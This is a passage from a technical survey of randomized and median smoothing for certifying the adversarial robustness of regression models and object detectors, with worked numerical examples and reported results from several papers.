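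The safety margin in the order statistics usually prevents this. With 2,000 runs, about 95% of the clean outputs typically lie below the upper end. By the Lipschitz lemma, an attack with ε/σ = 1.44 leaves at least 58% below it. The sample median of 2,000 new runs would exceed the upper end only if fewer than half of them fell below it, which is more than seven standard deviations below the expected share. But if the system predicts from only 100 runs to reduce computation, the sample median can exceed the upper end about 4% of the time in the worst case, a rate far above η.

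A formal guarantee for the sample median requires a slightly wider interval. With 2,000 runs, the sample median falls between about the 45th and 55th percentiles of the output distribution, with a 0.00001 probability of falling outside that range on each side. Applying the median lemma to these two percentiles instead of the 50th covers every value between them. For the box edge, this widens the typical interval from 199.8–216.2 to about 199.1–216.9. The failure probabilities of the two steps add up.

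This argument assumes that the system draws fresh noise for every prediction. An attacker who knew the noise draws in advance could search for a perturbation that moves the median output for those particular draws. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* explicitly assumes that the attacker knows the model completely but chooses the perturbation before the system draws the noise.

### Stopping early

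Sorting takes almost no time, so running the base predictor accounts for nearly all the computation. With 2,000 runs per image, certification takes 2,000 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction, as Chiang and colleagues acknowledge. Certifying their test set of 5,000 photographs required ten million runs of the detector. A graphics processor can handle many noisy copies at once, but small devices often cannot.

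A fixed n wastes runs on easy inputs. On hard inputs, it may give an interval that is too wide, and the user cannot simply add runs and test again, because each attempt has its own chance of failing and η bounds that chance for only one attempt.

Voráček solves both problems for classifiers with confidence sequences, which are intervals that can be updated after each run and that all hold at once with probability 1 − η. The simpler of two constructions checks the results only when the number of runs doubles, and gives each check a share of η, with the shares totaling at most η. The other uses a hypothetical gambler who bets on whether each noisy copy will receive the winning label. Each candidate value of that label's probability has its own game, with odds that are fair if the value is correct. In a fair game, the chance that the gambler's money ever grows by a factor of 1/η is at most η.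 The gambler can therefore check after every run and rule out any value for which the money has grown that much.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the betting method needed 531 runs on average to decide whether an image could be certified at radius 0.5, while an earlier adaptive method needed 1,976. At radius 2, the betting method averaged 2,130 runs and the earlier method 4,623. Lin and colleagues later measured 1.2 seconds per image for the betting method and 9.8 seconds for standard smoothing with 100,000 runs, at nearly the same certified accuracy.

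This works unchanged for medians if the user fixes a tolerance beforehand. Suppose the only requirement is that the box edge not move beyond 225. At ε/σ = 1.44, the median lemma guarantees this if at least 92.5% of the clean outputs are at most 225. Each noisy run then gives a yes or a no, as in a vote. If every output is at most 225, the doubling method can stop after 256 runs at η = 0.00001. The user must choose the tolerance without looking at those runs, so a requirement such as "within ten pixels of the prediction" needs separate runs to compute the prediction.

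If there is no tolerance to test, one can track the percentile itself. Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, constructed intervals for this purpose that hold at every sample size simultaneously, for any distribution. After n runs, the upper bound on the p-th percentile is the sample percentile at p + u, where

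u = 1.5 √(p(1 − p)L) + 0.8L, with L = (1.4 ln ln(2.1n) + ln(10/η))/n.

At 2,000 runs and η = 0.00001, this moves the upper end from the 92.5th to the 96.8th percentile, compared with the 95th for a fixed sample size. The bound on the box edge would be about 217.3 instead of 216.2. This is about one pixel looser, but the user may look at the interval at any time and stop whenever it is narrow enough.

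### Replacing the noisy runs

Other methods avoid most of the runs, but their guarantees are weaker. The Laplace-bridged smoothing of Lin and colleagues, also built for classifiers, approximates the network near the input by a linear function. Under this approximation, noise in the input produces network scores that follow a bell curve, which the method converts into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. Drawing 100,000 samples from this distribution is fast because it does not involve running the network. Certification took 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, and on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, the time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4.

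The confidence bound in this method covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real noisy outputs. This difference appears to be large. For networks trained without noise, the method gave a certified accuracy of 81.1% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and σ = 0.5, while real noisy runs gave 0.8%.

The Dirichlet step has no counterpart for numerical outputs, but the linear approximation does. It would treat the network as a linear predictor, so the interval would be f(x) plus or minus ε times the length of the gradient at x. For a network, this is only an estimate of how far a small perturbation can move the output, because it ignores how the gradient changes away from x. A certificate has to account for that change.

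The proxy certificates in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* deliberately give a weaker guarantee. A proxy is a rule that takes little compute, such as approving a prediction when the classifier's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the method runs the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled inputs. The guarantee is that on average at most 5% of future inputs will be approved even though an attack has changed their label. It does not apply to any particular input, and the error rate can be higher for some categories.

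On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the proxy needed one run to approve or reject a prediction, plus 50 to choose the label. It approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for full smoothing with 2,000 runs. At radius 0.5, the proxy approved 29% and full smoothing approved 55%. A second version runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. At radius 0.14, this version approved 72% of images and used 829 runs on average, while full smoothing used about 2.4 times as many.

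The experiments cover only classifiers, but the proof requires little more than a sound yes-or-no certificate. For a median, the certificate could check whether the certified interval stays within a chosen tolerance. An error would then be an approved prediction that an attack has moved by more than that tolerance. Finding a good proxy is harder, because most models that predict a distance or a coordinate return only the number, without the confidence that a classifier reports with every label.

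## What is guaranteed for each output coordinate, and for all of them together

The median lemma and the sampling procedure apply to a single number, but object detectors, depth estimators and most other models return several. Median smoothing therefore treats each of the m output coordinates as a separate predictor with its own median and certified interval.

### All intervals hold for the same perturbation

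Whichever perturbation δ shorter than ε an attacker chooses, the median lemma applies to it in every coordinate. If the interval for coordinate i runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, then

lᵢ ≤ (median of coordinate i at x + δ) ≤ uᵢ, for all i from 1 to m and every δ with ‖δ‖ < ε.

The smoothed output therefore stays inside a box in output space, formed by one interval per coordinate. This certified box is different from the bounding boxes that a detector predicts.

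Each coordinate's interval already allows for an attacker who uses the whole perturbation budget ε on that coordinate, so the budget does not need to be divided among them. Adding outputs therefore does not widen the existing intervals. It does not require more noisy runs either. Bahari and colleagues predict a pedestrian's next 12 positions (24 coordinates) and compute all the intervals from the same 100 runs.

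### Failure probabilities add up

The probability that at least one of several bounds fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. This rule, called the union bound, holds even when the failures depend on each other, as they do here because all coordinates share the same noise draws. The certified box has a lower and an upper bound for each of its m coordinates, so if each bound fails with probability at most η, the box fails with probability at most 2mη.

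Chiang and colleagues describe each detected object by five coordinates, four for the bounding box and one for the label. Each coordinate's interval has two ends, so a photograph with 100 objects has 100 × 5 × 2 = 1,000 ends. If each end has a probability of at most η = 0.00001 of being wrong, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 1%. In a test set of 5,000 such photographs, at most 50 on average would contain a wrong end.

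A smaller η compensates for this and widens the intervals only slightly. Suppose a model returns a cleaned-up version of the cat photograph, with 150,528 output numbers. To keep the total failure probability at 1%, η must fall to about 0.00000003. With 2,000 runs and ε/σ = 1.44, the upper end of each interval then moves from the 102nd largest output to about the 90th. For an output distributed like the box edge, this raises it from 216.2 to 216.5. The largest ε/σ with a finite interval falls from 2.53 to 2.38.

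Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, object that certifying every pixel of a large image separately accumulates uncertainty and leaves some pixels without a definite answer. Their objection concerns methods that certify a label for each pixel, where a stricter confidence limit can leave a pixel without a certificate. For a median, a stricter limit only widens the interval slightly.

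### Medians that do not belong together

Suppose a model returns each of (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) on a third of the noisy copies. In every coordinate, two thirds of the outputs are 0, so the vector of medians is (0, 0, 0), which the model never returns. If the three numbers are probabilities of three labels, they should add up to 1, but their medians add up to 0.

Percentile smoothing always gives each coordinate a value that the base predictor can output for it, but these values together may not form a possible output. Chiang and colleagues write more generally that percentile smoothing always returns a possible output of the base predictor, and they name bounding boxes as a case where this helps. If a detector places an object's left and right edges at (100, 200), (120, 400) and (300, 350) equally often, the medians are 120 and 350. The smoothed box then combines the left edge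 of the second prediction with the right edge of the third, and the detector never predicts that box.

Median smoothing preserves some relations between coordinates. If the predicted left edge is never to the right of the right edge, the same is true after smoothing, because a value that is always at least as large as another also has a median at least as large. Smoothing is not guaranteed to preserve sums, lengths or shapes.

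### Corners that no attack can reach

For example, the predictor f(x) = (x₁, x₂) returns the first two input numbers, and its smoothed version returns the same two because the noise has median zero. A perturbation of length at most ε can move the output anywhere within a disc of radius ε. The certified intervals, x₁ ± ε and x₂ ± ε, form a square around this disc. Each interval is exact, but reaching a corner of the square would take a perturbation of length √2 ε.

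With m outputs of this kind, the reachable set is a ball of radius ε, and the corners of the certified box are √m times as far from the center as the ball's surface is, or ten times as far for m = 100. At m = 10, the ball fills only 0.25% of the box's volume.

The gap matters when one converts the box into a single distance. Bahari and colleagues measure the size of a certified region by the distance from the prediction to the region's farthest corner. A position on the ground has only two coordinates, so this overstates the possible movement by at most 41% when the intervals are exact. For an image with thousands of pixels, the same calculation could overstate the movement by a factor of a hundred or more.

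### The choice of axes

Both the prediction and the certified box depend on the coordinate system used for the model's output. Suppose a model returns the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), but rotating the axes by 45 degrees, taking the medians and rotating the result back gives (0.5, 0.5).

Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, worked out which symmetries smoothing preserves. The coordinate-wise median preserves symmetry under reordering the coordinates and rescaling each one, but generally not under rotations. That is a drawback for a model that predicts the forces on the atoms of a molecule, because the force vectors should rotate with the molecule.

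If an application depends on a particular combination of outputs, one can certify that combination directly as another scalar. Suppose noise shifts the left and right edges of a bounding box together. The edge positions are normally distributed around 208 and 308 pixels with a standard deviation of 5, while the width is normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of only 1. At ε/σ = 1.44, the certified intervals for the edges are 200.8–215.2 and 300.8–315.2. From these alone, the width could be between 85.6 and 114.4. Computing the width on every noisy copy and sorting the widths gives a certified interval of 98.6–101.4.

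This uses the same noisy runs and adds 2η to the failure probability, but the interval applies to the median width, which may differ from the difference between the median edges. In the example with three labels, the median of the sum is 1 and the sum of the medians is 0. A system that relies on the certified width should therefore return the median width as a separate output.

### Center smoothing

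The distance from a fixed reference output is also a scalar, and it can be defined for almost any kind of output. Kumar and Goldstein use this distance to certify the output as a whole. Their method, center smoothing, requires a distance between outputs, such as Euclidean distance, the number of differing pixels, or one minus the overlap of two bounding boxes. The smoothed predictor returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs for noisy copies of the input.

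The proof uses the same yes-or-no step as the median lemma:

1. Let c be the centre at the clean input. Choose a radius ρ large enough that more than a fraction Φ(ε/σ) of the noisy outputs lie within ρ of c.
2. By the Lipschitz lemma, a perturbation of length at most ε leaves more than half of the outputs within ρ of c.
3. Let c′ be the centre at the perturbed input. Its ball is the smallest one that contains half of the outputs there, so its radius is at most ρ.
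4. The ball around c contains more than half of these outputs and the ball around c′ at least half, so the two balls overlap.
5. A point in the overlap is within ρ of both centres. The distance between c and c′ is therefore at most 2ρ.

Finding the smallest ball exactly is too hard for many distances, so the practical algorithm makes 10,000 noisy runs and returns the output with the smallest median distance to the others. The ball around this output has at most twice the smallest possible radius, which loosens the guarantee from 2ρ to 3ρ. The algorithm then uses a fresh sample of the same size to check that the ball contains close to half of the outputs, and gives no answer if the check fails. It uses another million runs to estimate ρ. The total failure probability is 1%. Each input took one to three minutes.

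Kumar and Goldstein used fewer runs for a face detector, with 5,000 to find the centre and 10,000 to estimate ρ. With ε = 2σ and budgets up to 0.5, the median certificate over fifty photographs guaranteed at least 80% overlap between the bounding boxes before and after an attack. They also certified an image generator using a perceptual distance, which compares two images by the features a neural network extracts from them. This distance satisfies only a weak form of the triangle inequality, the rule behind step 5, so the factor rises from 3 to 10.

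The factor of 2 or 3 makes center smoothing a poor choice when the output is a single number. In the box edge example at ε/σ = 1.44, 92.5% of the noisy outputs lie within 8.9 pixels of the centre. Center smoothing therefore certifies that the output moves by at most 17.8 pixels, or about 27 with the practical algorithm, compared with 7.2 for the median. Center smoothing's bound is also at least 6.7 pixels however small ε is, because half of the noisy outputs lie within 3.4 pixels of the centre.

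Having many outputs does not by itself change this. The table shows each method's bound on how far the output can move, in Euclidean distance, for the predictor that returns its first m inputs. The budget is again ε/σ = 1.44, and the column for center smoothing assumes an exact centre.

| Outputs m | Largest possible movement | Farthest corner of the certified box | Center smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
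| 1 | 1.44σ | 1.44σ | 3.56σ |
| 2 | 1.44σ | 2.04σ | 4.55σ |
| 100 | 1.44σ | 14.4σ | 22.0σ |

For 100 outputs, center smoothing matches the box only when ε reaches about 2.3σ. Its radius ρ has to cover the spread that the noise causes in all the outputs together, which here is much larger than the effect of the attack.

Center smoothing does better when different outputs switch on different noisy copies. For example, suppose a model has 1,000 outputs, each of which depends on its own input dimension and switches from 0 to 1 when that input rises by 1.28σ. Each output is 1 on 10% of the noisy copies, so its median is 0. At ε/σ = 1.44, the upper end of its interval is the 92.5th percentile, which is 1. The certified box therefore includes the case where all 1,000 medians have switched. But a typical noisy copy switches only about 100 outputs, and about 93% of copies switch at most 114. If distance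 is the number of outputs that differ, then ρ = 114, and center smoothing with an exact centre proves that at most 228 outputs can switch.

It also has advantages that do not depend on tightness. The practical algorithm always returns an output that the model produced on some noisy copy of the input, so all the coordinates come from the same output. If the centre is exact and the distance is Euclidean, rotating the outputs rotates the prediction in the same way. Schuchardt and colleagues used this for molecular forces, where the average certified change was 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's average error. However, the perturbations were at most 2 femtometres, about a fifty-thousandth of an ångström, while distances between atoms are on the order of an ångström.

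Outputs that fall into separate groups remain difficult, because a small perturbation can move the smallest ball from one group to another. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) divides the output space into regions, discards a fraction α of outputs as outliers, and averages the rest. Its certificate is a lower bound on the probability that the smoothed output lands in a given set, which suits models whose predictions are random.

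### Certifying the direction of a feature vector

Some models return a vector of several hundred numbers whose direction matters more than any single entry. CLIP, for example, matches photographs with captions by turning each into a vector of length 1, called a feature vector. It compares two feature vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) certifies this similarity with a form of mean smoothing.

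Their smoothed predictor averages the feature vectors of the noisy copies. To certify it, they compute the cosine similarity between each noisy feature vector and the clean one. If the average similarity is a, then S = (1 + a)/2 lies between 0 and 1, and the Lipschitz lemma applies. After any perturbation of length at most ε, the average similarity is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1.

The average of unit vectors has length at most 1, so if the bound is positive, the cosine similarity between the averaged vector and the clean one is at least the average similarity. For a = 0.9 and ε/σ = 0.5, this cosine similarity is guaranteed to be at least 0.75.

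At σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, Xia and colleagues could not certify a similarity above 0.5 for any test image using unmodified feature encoders. After they added a denoiser in front of the encoder and a small correcting network behind it, they certified 37% of images for CLIP and 56% for SigLIP 2, a similar model. Each image took 10,000 runs, and the test images came from the same 50 categories as the training images.

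A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which can be far too large to preserve the choice of caption. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with the best caption and 0.20 with the runner-up, and the two captions have a similarity of 0.5 with each other. The condition Xia and colleagues derive for keeping the best caption then requires a similarity above 0.995 between the clean and attacked features. Certifying the gap between the two caption scores as a scalar is easier. If the gap is normally distributed with mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.03, the median lemma guarantees that its median stays above 0.05 at ε/σ = 1.44.

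The certified box can also imply a higher cosine similarity than this formula. Suppose a feature vector has 768 entries, and each varies under the noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The average similarity is then about 0.83, and at ε/σ = 0.5 the formula guarantees 0.62. The interval for each median extends 0.01 to either side, so even the farthest corner of the box has a similarity of about 0.94 with the clean vector of medians. The formula gives a weaker guarantee here because it uses only the average of the similarities, as the simple bound for mean smoothing does. It gives a stronger guarantee than the box when errors jump between entries, as in the example with 1,000 switches, because many intervals can then be wide even though each noisy vector stays close to the clean one.

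### One perturbation for all outputs

At a corner of the certified box, every output has moved as far as its own interval allows. Reaching that corner might take a different perturbation for each output, but all outputs come from the same perturbed input. In the example with 1,000 switches, moving one median takes a change of 1.28σ in its own input dimension, and moving two takes a perturbation of length 1.28σ × √2 ≈ 1.81σ. An attacker with a budget of 1.44σ can therefore switch only one output, compared with 228 under center smoothing and 1,000 under the certified box.

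A collective certificate applies this argument to a real model. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first appeared in 2021) develops the method for networks that label every node of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. Each paper's label depends only on the features of papers within two citation steps. The method starts with a separate certificate for each label and a list of the inputs that can affect it. An optimisation program then distributes the attacker's budget over the inputs to break as many certificates as possible, counting for each label only the changes that can affect it. The number of certificates that survive the worst distribution is the guaranteed number of stable labels.

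Solving this exactly is slow for large graphs, so the program also allows fractional changes. This can only make the attacker stronger, so the guarantee remains valid. On Citeseer, a network of 2,110 papers, the average certified number of deleted features rose from 7 to 352, and each certificate took 0.29 seconds. The budget here is a count of deleted features instead of an l2 distance.

The gain depends on locality, meaning that different outputs depend on different parts of the input. If all outputs depend on the whole input and each has an ordinary l2 radius, the program adds nothing. The certificates then cannot rule out that one perturbation of length ε changes every output whose radius is smaller than ε.

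Most image models are only partly local, since distant pixels have some influence on each output. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, handle these by adding little noise near the output in question and more noise far away. If an output's winning label has probability p, and σⱼ is the noise level in input dimension j for that output, then the label is stable as long as

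Σ (δⱼ/σⱼ)² < (Φ⁻¹(p))².

Changes far from the output count for less, because σⱼ is larger there. An attacker who mostly changes one corner of a photograph therefore uses little of the perturbation budget for labels in the opposite corner. In an experiment that labelled every pixel of a photograph, the separate certificates covered perturbations of size at most 0.45, and combining them raised that limit to 1.15.

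The extra noise distributions require many more runs. The experiment divided each photograph into 15 regions, each with its own noise distribution, and used 10,240 runs per region. With the same total of 153,600 runs, ordinary smoothing gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness over most of the range. In a separate test with a model whose outputs each depended on only a quarter of the photograph, collective certificates clearly beat separate ones at equal accuracy, and both beat center smoothing.

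These experiments certify labels, but the optimisation program only needs a limit on the perturbation for each output, so it could also handle medians. For a depth estimator, one could choose a tolerance of ten centimetres and find, for each pixel, the largest perturbation that keeps its certified interval within that tolerance. The program would then limit how many pixels can leave their tolerance at once. It would not help a user who needs every pixel to stay within tolerance, because an attacker can use the whole perturbation budget on the weakest pixel, so that guarantee holds only up to the smallest of the pixels' limits.

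## Certifying an object detector

These guarantees assume that a model returns the same number of outputs in the same order for every input. An object detector instead returns a list of boxes, and noise can change the list's length and order. Chiang and colleagues therefore had to turn each list into a fixed-length vector before they could apply median smoothing.

### Turning a list of boxes into a vector

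YOLOv3, the detector in most of the paper's experiments, proposes many more boxes than there are objects. Each box comes with a label and an objectness score, which measures the network's confidence that the box contains an object. A filter called non-maximum suppression discards boxes whose score is below a threshold. It then keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any others that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Chiang and colleagues treat the network and the filter together as the base predictor, so the proof does not depend on how either one works.

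For each noisy copy of a photograph, the method places the detector's boxes in numbered slots. Each slot holds five coordinates: the positions of the box's four edges and its label as a whole number. If there are fewer boxes than slots, the method fills the empty slots with infinity. Every coordinate of every slot then has exactly one value per noisy copy, so the procedure for a single number applies to each coordinate.

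With 2,000 runs and ε/σ = 1.44, a certified interval extends from the 102nd smallest value to the 1,899th. A box can therefore be certified only if it appears on at least 1,899 of the 2,000 copies. If it appears on fewer, the upper ends of its slot's intervals are infinite, and the certificate cannot rule out an attack that makes the box disappear. The box's label is certified only if both ends of the label's interval are the same number.

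The order in which the detector lists its boxes also affects the certificate. Suppose a photograph shows a dog with its left edge at pixel 100 and a car with its left edge at pixel 300. The detector finds the car on every noisy copy but the dog on only half of them. If it lists the boxes from left to right, the first slot holds the dog on half of the copies and the car on the other half, so the interval for the left edge runs from 100 to 300. The second slot holds the car on half of the copies and is empty on the rest. Neither slot gives a useful certificate, even though the detector found the car in the same place every time.

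Chiang and colleagues reduce this problem by sorting and binning the boxes. Sorting puts the boxes in a consistent order, either by objectness score or by the position of their centres. Binning gives separate slots to different groups of boxes, which can be grouped by label, by which cell of a 3 × 3 grid contains the box's centre, or by both. If dogs and cars have separate bins, the car stays in the first slot of its own bin even when the dog is missing. However, when boxes are binned by location, a box whose centre lies near a grid line may switch cells between noisy copies, leaving both slots empty part of the time.

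### Removing the noise first

YOLOv3 was trained on clean photographs and performs poorly on noisy ones. Chiang and colleagues put a denoising network in front of it rather than retraining it. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced this technique for pretrained classifiers. The guarantee remains valid because the median lemma holds for any base predictor, including a denoiser followed by YOLOv3. Both the noise and the attacker's perturbation are added to the image before it reaches the denoiser.

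The denoiser narrows the interval by making the noisy copies look more alike, so that the detector places its boxes more consistently. The same two percentiles still form the interval. If the denoiser reduced the standard deviation of the earlier box edge from 5 pixels to 2, the exact interval at ε/σ = 1.44 would shrink from 14.4 pixels wide to 5.8. The denoiser also helps the detector find an object in the required 1,899 copies.

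In *Denoised Smoothing*, certified accuracy came close to that of noise-trained classifiers only when the denoiser was trained using the classifier it was meant to protect. Chiang and colleagues used an off-the-shelf denoiser that was not adapted to YOLOv3. Better denoisers now exist, such as the diffusion models that Sun and colleagues and others use with classifiers. These could denoise a detector's inputs without changing the proof.

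### When a box counts as correct

A predicted box rarely matches the true one exactly, so detection benchmarks measure their overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Chiang and colleagues call a box certifiably correct if its label is certified and its IoU with the true box stays above 0.5 for every combination of edge positions within the certified intervals.

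As one edge of the box moves and the other three stay fixed, the IoU rises until the edge reaches its true position and then falls, so it is lowest at one end of the edge's interval. The worst-case IoU is therefore the lowest among the 2⁴ = 16 boxes formed by placing each of the four edges at one of the two ends of its interval. If the intervals for two opposite edges overlap, the box could shrink to nothing, and the worst-case IoU is zero.

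Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square, with its left edge at 208, right edge at 308, top at 100 and bottom at 200. The smoothed detector predicts it exactly, and each certified interval extends eight pixels to either side, about the same as for the earlier box edge with 2,000 runs. Four of the 16 extreme boxes are:

| Extreme box | Left and right | Top and bottom | Shared area | Total area | IoU |
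|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 216, 300 | 108, 192 | 7,056 | 10,000 | 0.71 |
| Largest | 200, 316 | 92, 208 | 10,000 | 13,456 | 0.74 |
| Shifted right and down | 216, 316 | 108, 208 | 8,464 | 11,536 | 0.73 |
| Narrow and tall | 216, 300 | 92, 208 | 8,400 | 11,344 | 0.74 |

The smallest box has the lowest IoU of all 16, and since that IoU, 0.71, is above 0.5, the prediction is certifiably correct. For an object 40 pixels square, the same eight-pixel margins would allow a box of 24 by 24 pixels with an IoU of 0.36, and the certificate would fail. A square object must be at least 55 pixels wide to pass with these margins, and wider if the prediction is slightly off.

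### Certified precision, recall and average precision

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the objectness threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall.

Certified recall is the number of certifiably correct boxes divided by the number of real objects. Certified precision is the same number divided by the most boxes the detector could predict under any allowed perturbation. This maximum includes every slot an attack might fill, which at these settings means every slot filled on at least 102 noisy copies. A slot filled on 1,000 copies therefore lowers certified precision but cannot add to certified recall.

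Sorting and binning make it difficult to calculate the whole curve, so Chiang and colleagues use five objectness thresholds and add up the area under the resulting steps. With their best settings, they obtained:

| Objectness threshold | Precision | Recall | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 91.9% | 20.9% | 29.7% | 11.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 25.3% | 25.9% | 13.3% |
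| 0.4 | 81.7% | 29.2% | 21.3% | 14.4% |
| 0.2 | 71.9% | 34.2% | 15.1% | 15.0% |
| 0.1 | 60.3% | 37.9% | 10.1% | 14.7% |

The certified columns give an AP of 4.2%. The top row contributes 3.4 of those 4.2 points (0.114 × 0.297), because lower thresholds add few certified boxes.

The certificates are stronger for individual objects than an AP of 4.2% suggests. At a threshold of 0.8, the smoothed detector correctly finds 20.9% of the objects and certifies 11.4%, so more than half of its correct boxes have a guarantee. Certified precision is low partly because extra boxes might appear under attack. For every 100 real objects, the detector predicts about 23 boxes on clean photographs, but the certificate has to allow for 38.

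### Results on COCO

The main experiments used all 5,000 test images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. They kept the earlier settings of ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25. A perturbation of length 0.36 spread evenly over a 416-by-416-pixel colour photograph changes each colour value by about an eighth of one brightness step.

Without smoothing, YOLOv3 had an AP of 48.66%. The table shows the results after smoothing. For the detector without the denoiser, Chiang and colleagues give the AP only for sorting by location.

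| Binning | Sorting | AP | Certified AP | AP without denoiser | Certified AP without denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Objectness | 17.60% | 1.24% | – | – |
| None | Location | 21.51% | 1.24% | 5.85% | 0.14% |
| Label | Objectness | 25.27% | 2.67% | – | – |
| Label | Location | 29.75% | 3.32% | 8.58% | 0.32% |
| Grid cell | Objectness | 27.48% | 3.23% | – | – |
| Grid cell | Location | 28.90% | 2.67% | 8.03% | 0.32% |
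| Both | Objectness | 30.32% | 3.97% | – | – |
| Both | Location | 32.04% | 4.18% | 9.49% | 0.44% |

Smoothing therefore lowers AP on clean photographs by about a third, even with the best settings. Part of this drop may come from how AP is calculated, since the five thresholds leave out the highest-recall part of the curve. The denoiser makes the largest difference, raising certified AP from 0.44% to 4.18% with both kinds of binning. Binning more than triples certified AP, which suggests that much of the loss comes from matching the wrong boxes.

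Sorting by location usually works better than sorting by objectness, but not at low thresholds. With both kinds of binning and a threshold of 0.1, certified recall is 14.7% for location and 16.0% for objectness. This is probably because low thresholds let in many uncertain boxes, which appear on only some noisy copies. When boxes are sorted by location, such a box can push all later boxes into different slots, while sorting by objectness tends to put it last.

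In a smaller test on 500 images, Chiang and colleagues varied the perturbation budget at an objectness threshold of 0.8. Clean recall was 16.1%. Certified recall fell from 13.5% at ε = 0.10 to 6.8% at ε = 0.50, while certified precision fell from 63% to 16%. Certified precision fell faster because a larger budget also increases the number of extra boxes an attack might produce.

A better base detector did not give better certificates:

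| Base detector | AP without smoothing | AP with smoothing | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Chiang and colleagues found this surprising. They used the settings that had worked best for YOLOv3, which may have put the other two detectors at a disadvantage. But a certificate also depends on how consistent a detector's predictions are under noise, which ordinary AP does not measure.

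### Loose certificate or weak attack?

At a threshold of 0.8, the certificate does not rule out an attack that lowers recall from 20.9% to 11.4%. After a reviewer asked for an attack tailored to the defence, Chiang and colleagues adapted Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which targets the labels that a detector assigns to its proposed boxes, and used it against their best smoothed detector. Recall fell by only 1.1%, and they concluded that the certificate is probably quite loose.

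A weak attack could produce the same result. DAG took 20 steps, each based on a gradient estimated from five noisy copies, a very small sample for a detector that returns the median of 2,000. It also targets labels, although moving the edges of a box would lower recall too. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) ran DAG for 100 steps so that it would use its whole perturbation budget. On photographs of road traffic, it cut the mean AP of an undefended detector from 79.8% to 20.9%, though with a budget of 1.0 rather than 0.36. Chiang and colleagues do not report how their attack affects YOLOv3 without smoothing at 0.36, so it is unclear how much of the resistance comes from smoothing.

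The certificate can also be loose because it assumes the worst case for each object and each box edge separately, although a single perturbation has to affect them all. The size of this effect on COCO is unknown.

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. It uses median smoothing to certify detectors that locate the car in front in three dimensions. Some of these detectors combine a camera with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The attacker controls only one number, the angle of the front car, and may rotate the car up to a chosen limit. Because rotation changes many pixels at once, *COMMIT* divides the range of angles into steps of 0.1 degrees, computes a certificate at each step and takes the worst one.

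Each certificate must cover the l2 changes between neighbouring steps. The camera image and the LiDAR points receive noise at separate levels, σₓ and σₚ. If the changes are at most Mₓ and Mₚ, the quantity

√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²)

takes the place of ε/σ in the median lemma. The proof also assumes that the largest change within a step occurs at its end, which Huang and colleagues checked only by experiment.

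For the attack, they tried angles 0.01 degrees apart and took the worst result, which is close to an exhaustive search. The results for CLOCs, a detector that uses both sensors, were:

| Largest rotation | Car detected, under attack | Car detected, certified | Box correct, under attack | Box correct, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 88.7% | 88.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 15° | 66.1% | 66.1% | 98.4% | 87.1% |
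| 20° | 50.0% | 50.0% | 98.4% | 69.4% |
| 30° | 50.0% | 50.0% | 98.4% | 53.2% |

A car counts as detected if the detector's confidence is at least 0.8, and its box counts as correct if the IoU is above 0.5. When the attacker varies the angle, the certified detection rate equals the detection rate under attack. Confidence is a single number, whereas the certificate for the box combines the intervals of seven coordinates and becomes much looser as the angle grows. For a detector that uses only the camera, 82% of boxes stayed correct under attack at 10 degrees, but the method certified none. This suggests that using the worst-case IoU makes box certificates loose. The bound on confidence can also be loose. When the attacker could place the car anywhere from 10 to 11 metres away, CLOCs detected 93.5% of cars under attack, but detection was certified for only 67.7%.

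### Certified detectors since 2020

The figures from *COMMIT* cannot be compared with the 4.2% on COCO, because the task was easier. Huang and colleagues used small simulated images with one car to find, and every detector reached 100% on clean data after training with noise. Kumar and Goldstein also had an easier task when they certified 80% overlap for a face detector. There was one box per photograph, and they measured its overlap with the prediction on the clean photograph, not with the true position of the face.

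In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (2026), Liu, Chi and colleagues certify the original detector on COCO without smoothing it. For each object, they use 37,000 random perturbations to estimate the range of the network's outputs. They then check whether any outputs in that range could make non-maximum suppression lose the object. If none could, they can state with 98% confidence that at least 98% of random perturbations leave the object correctly detected.

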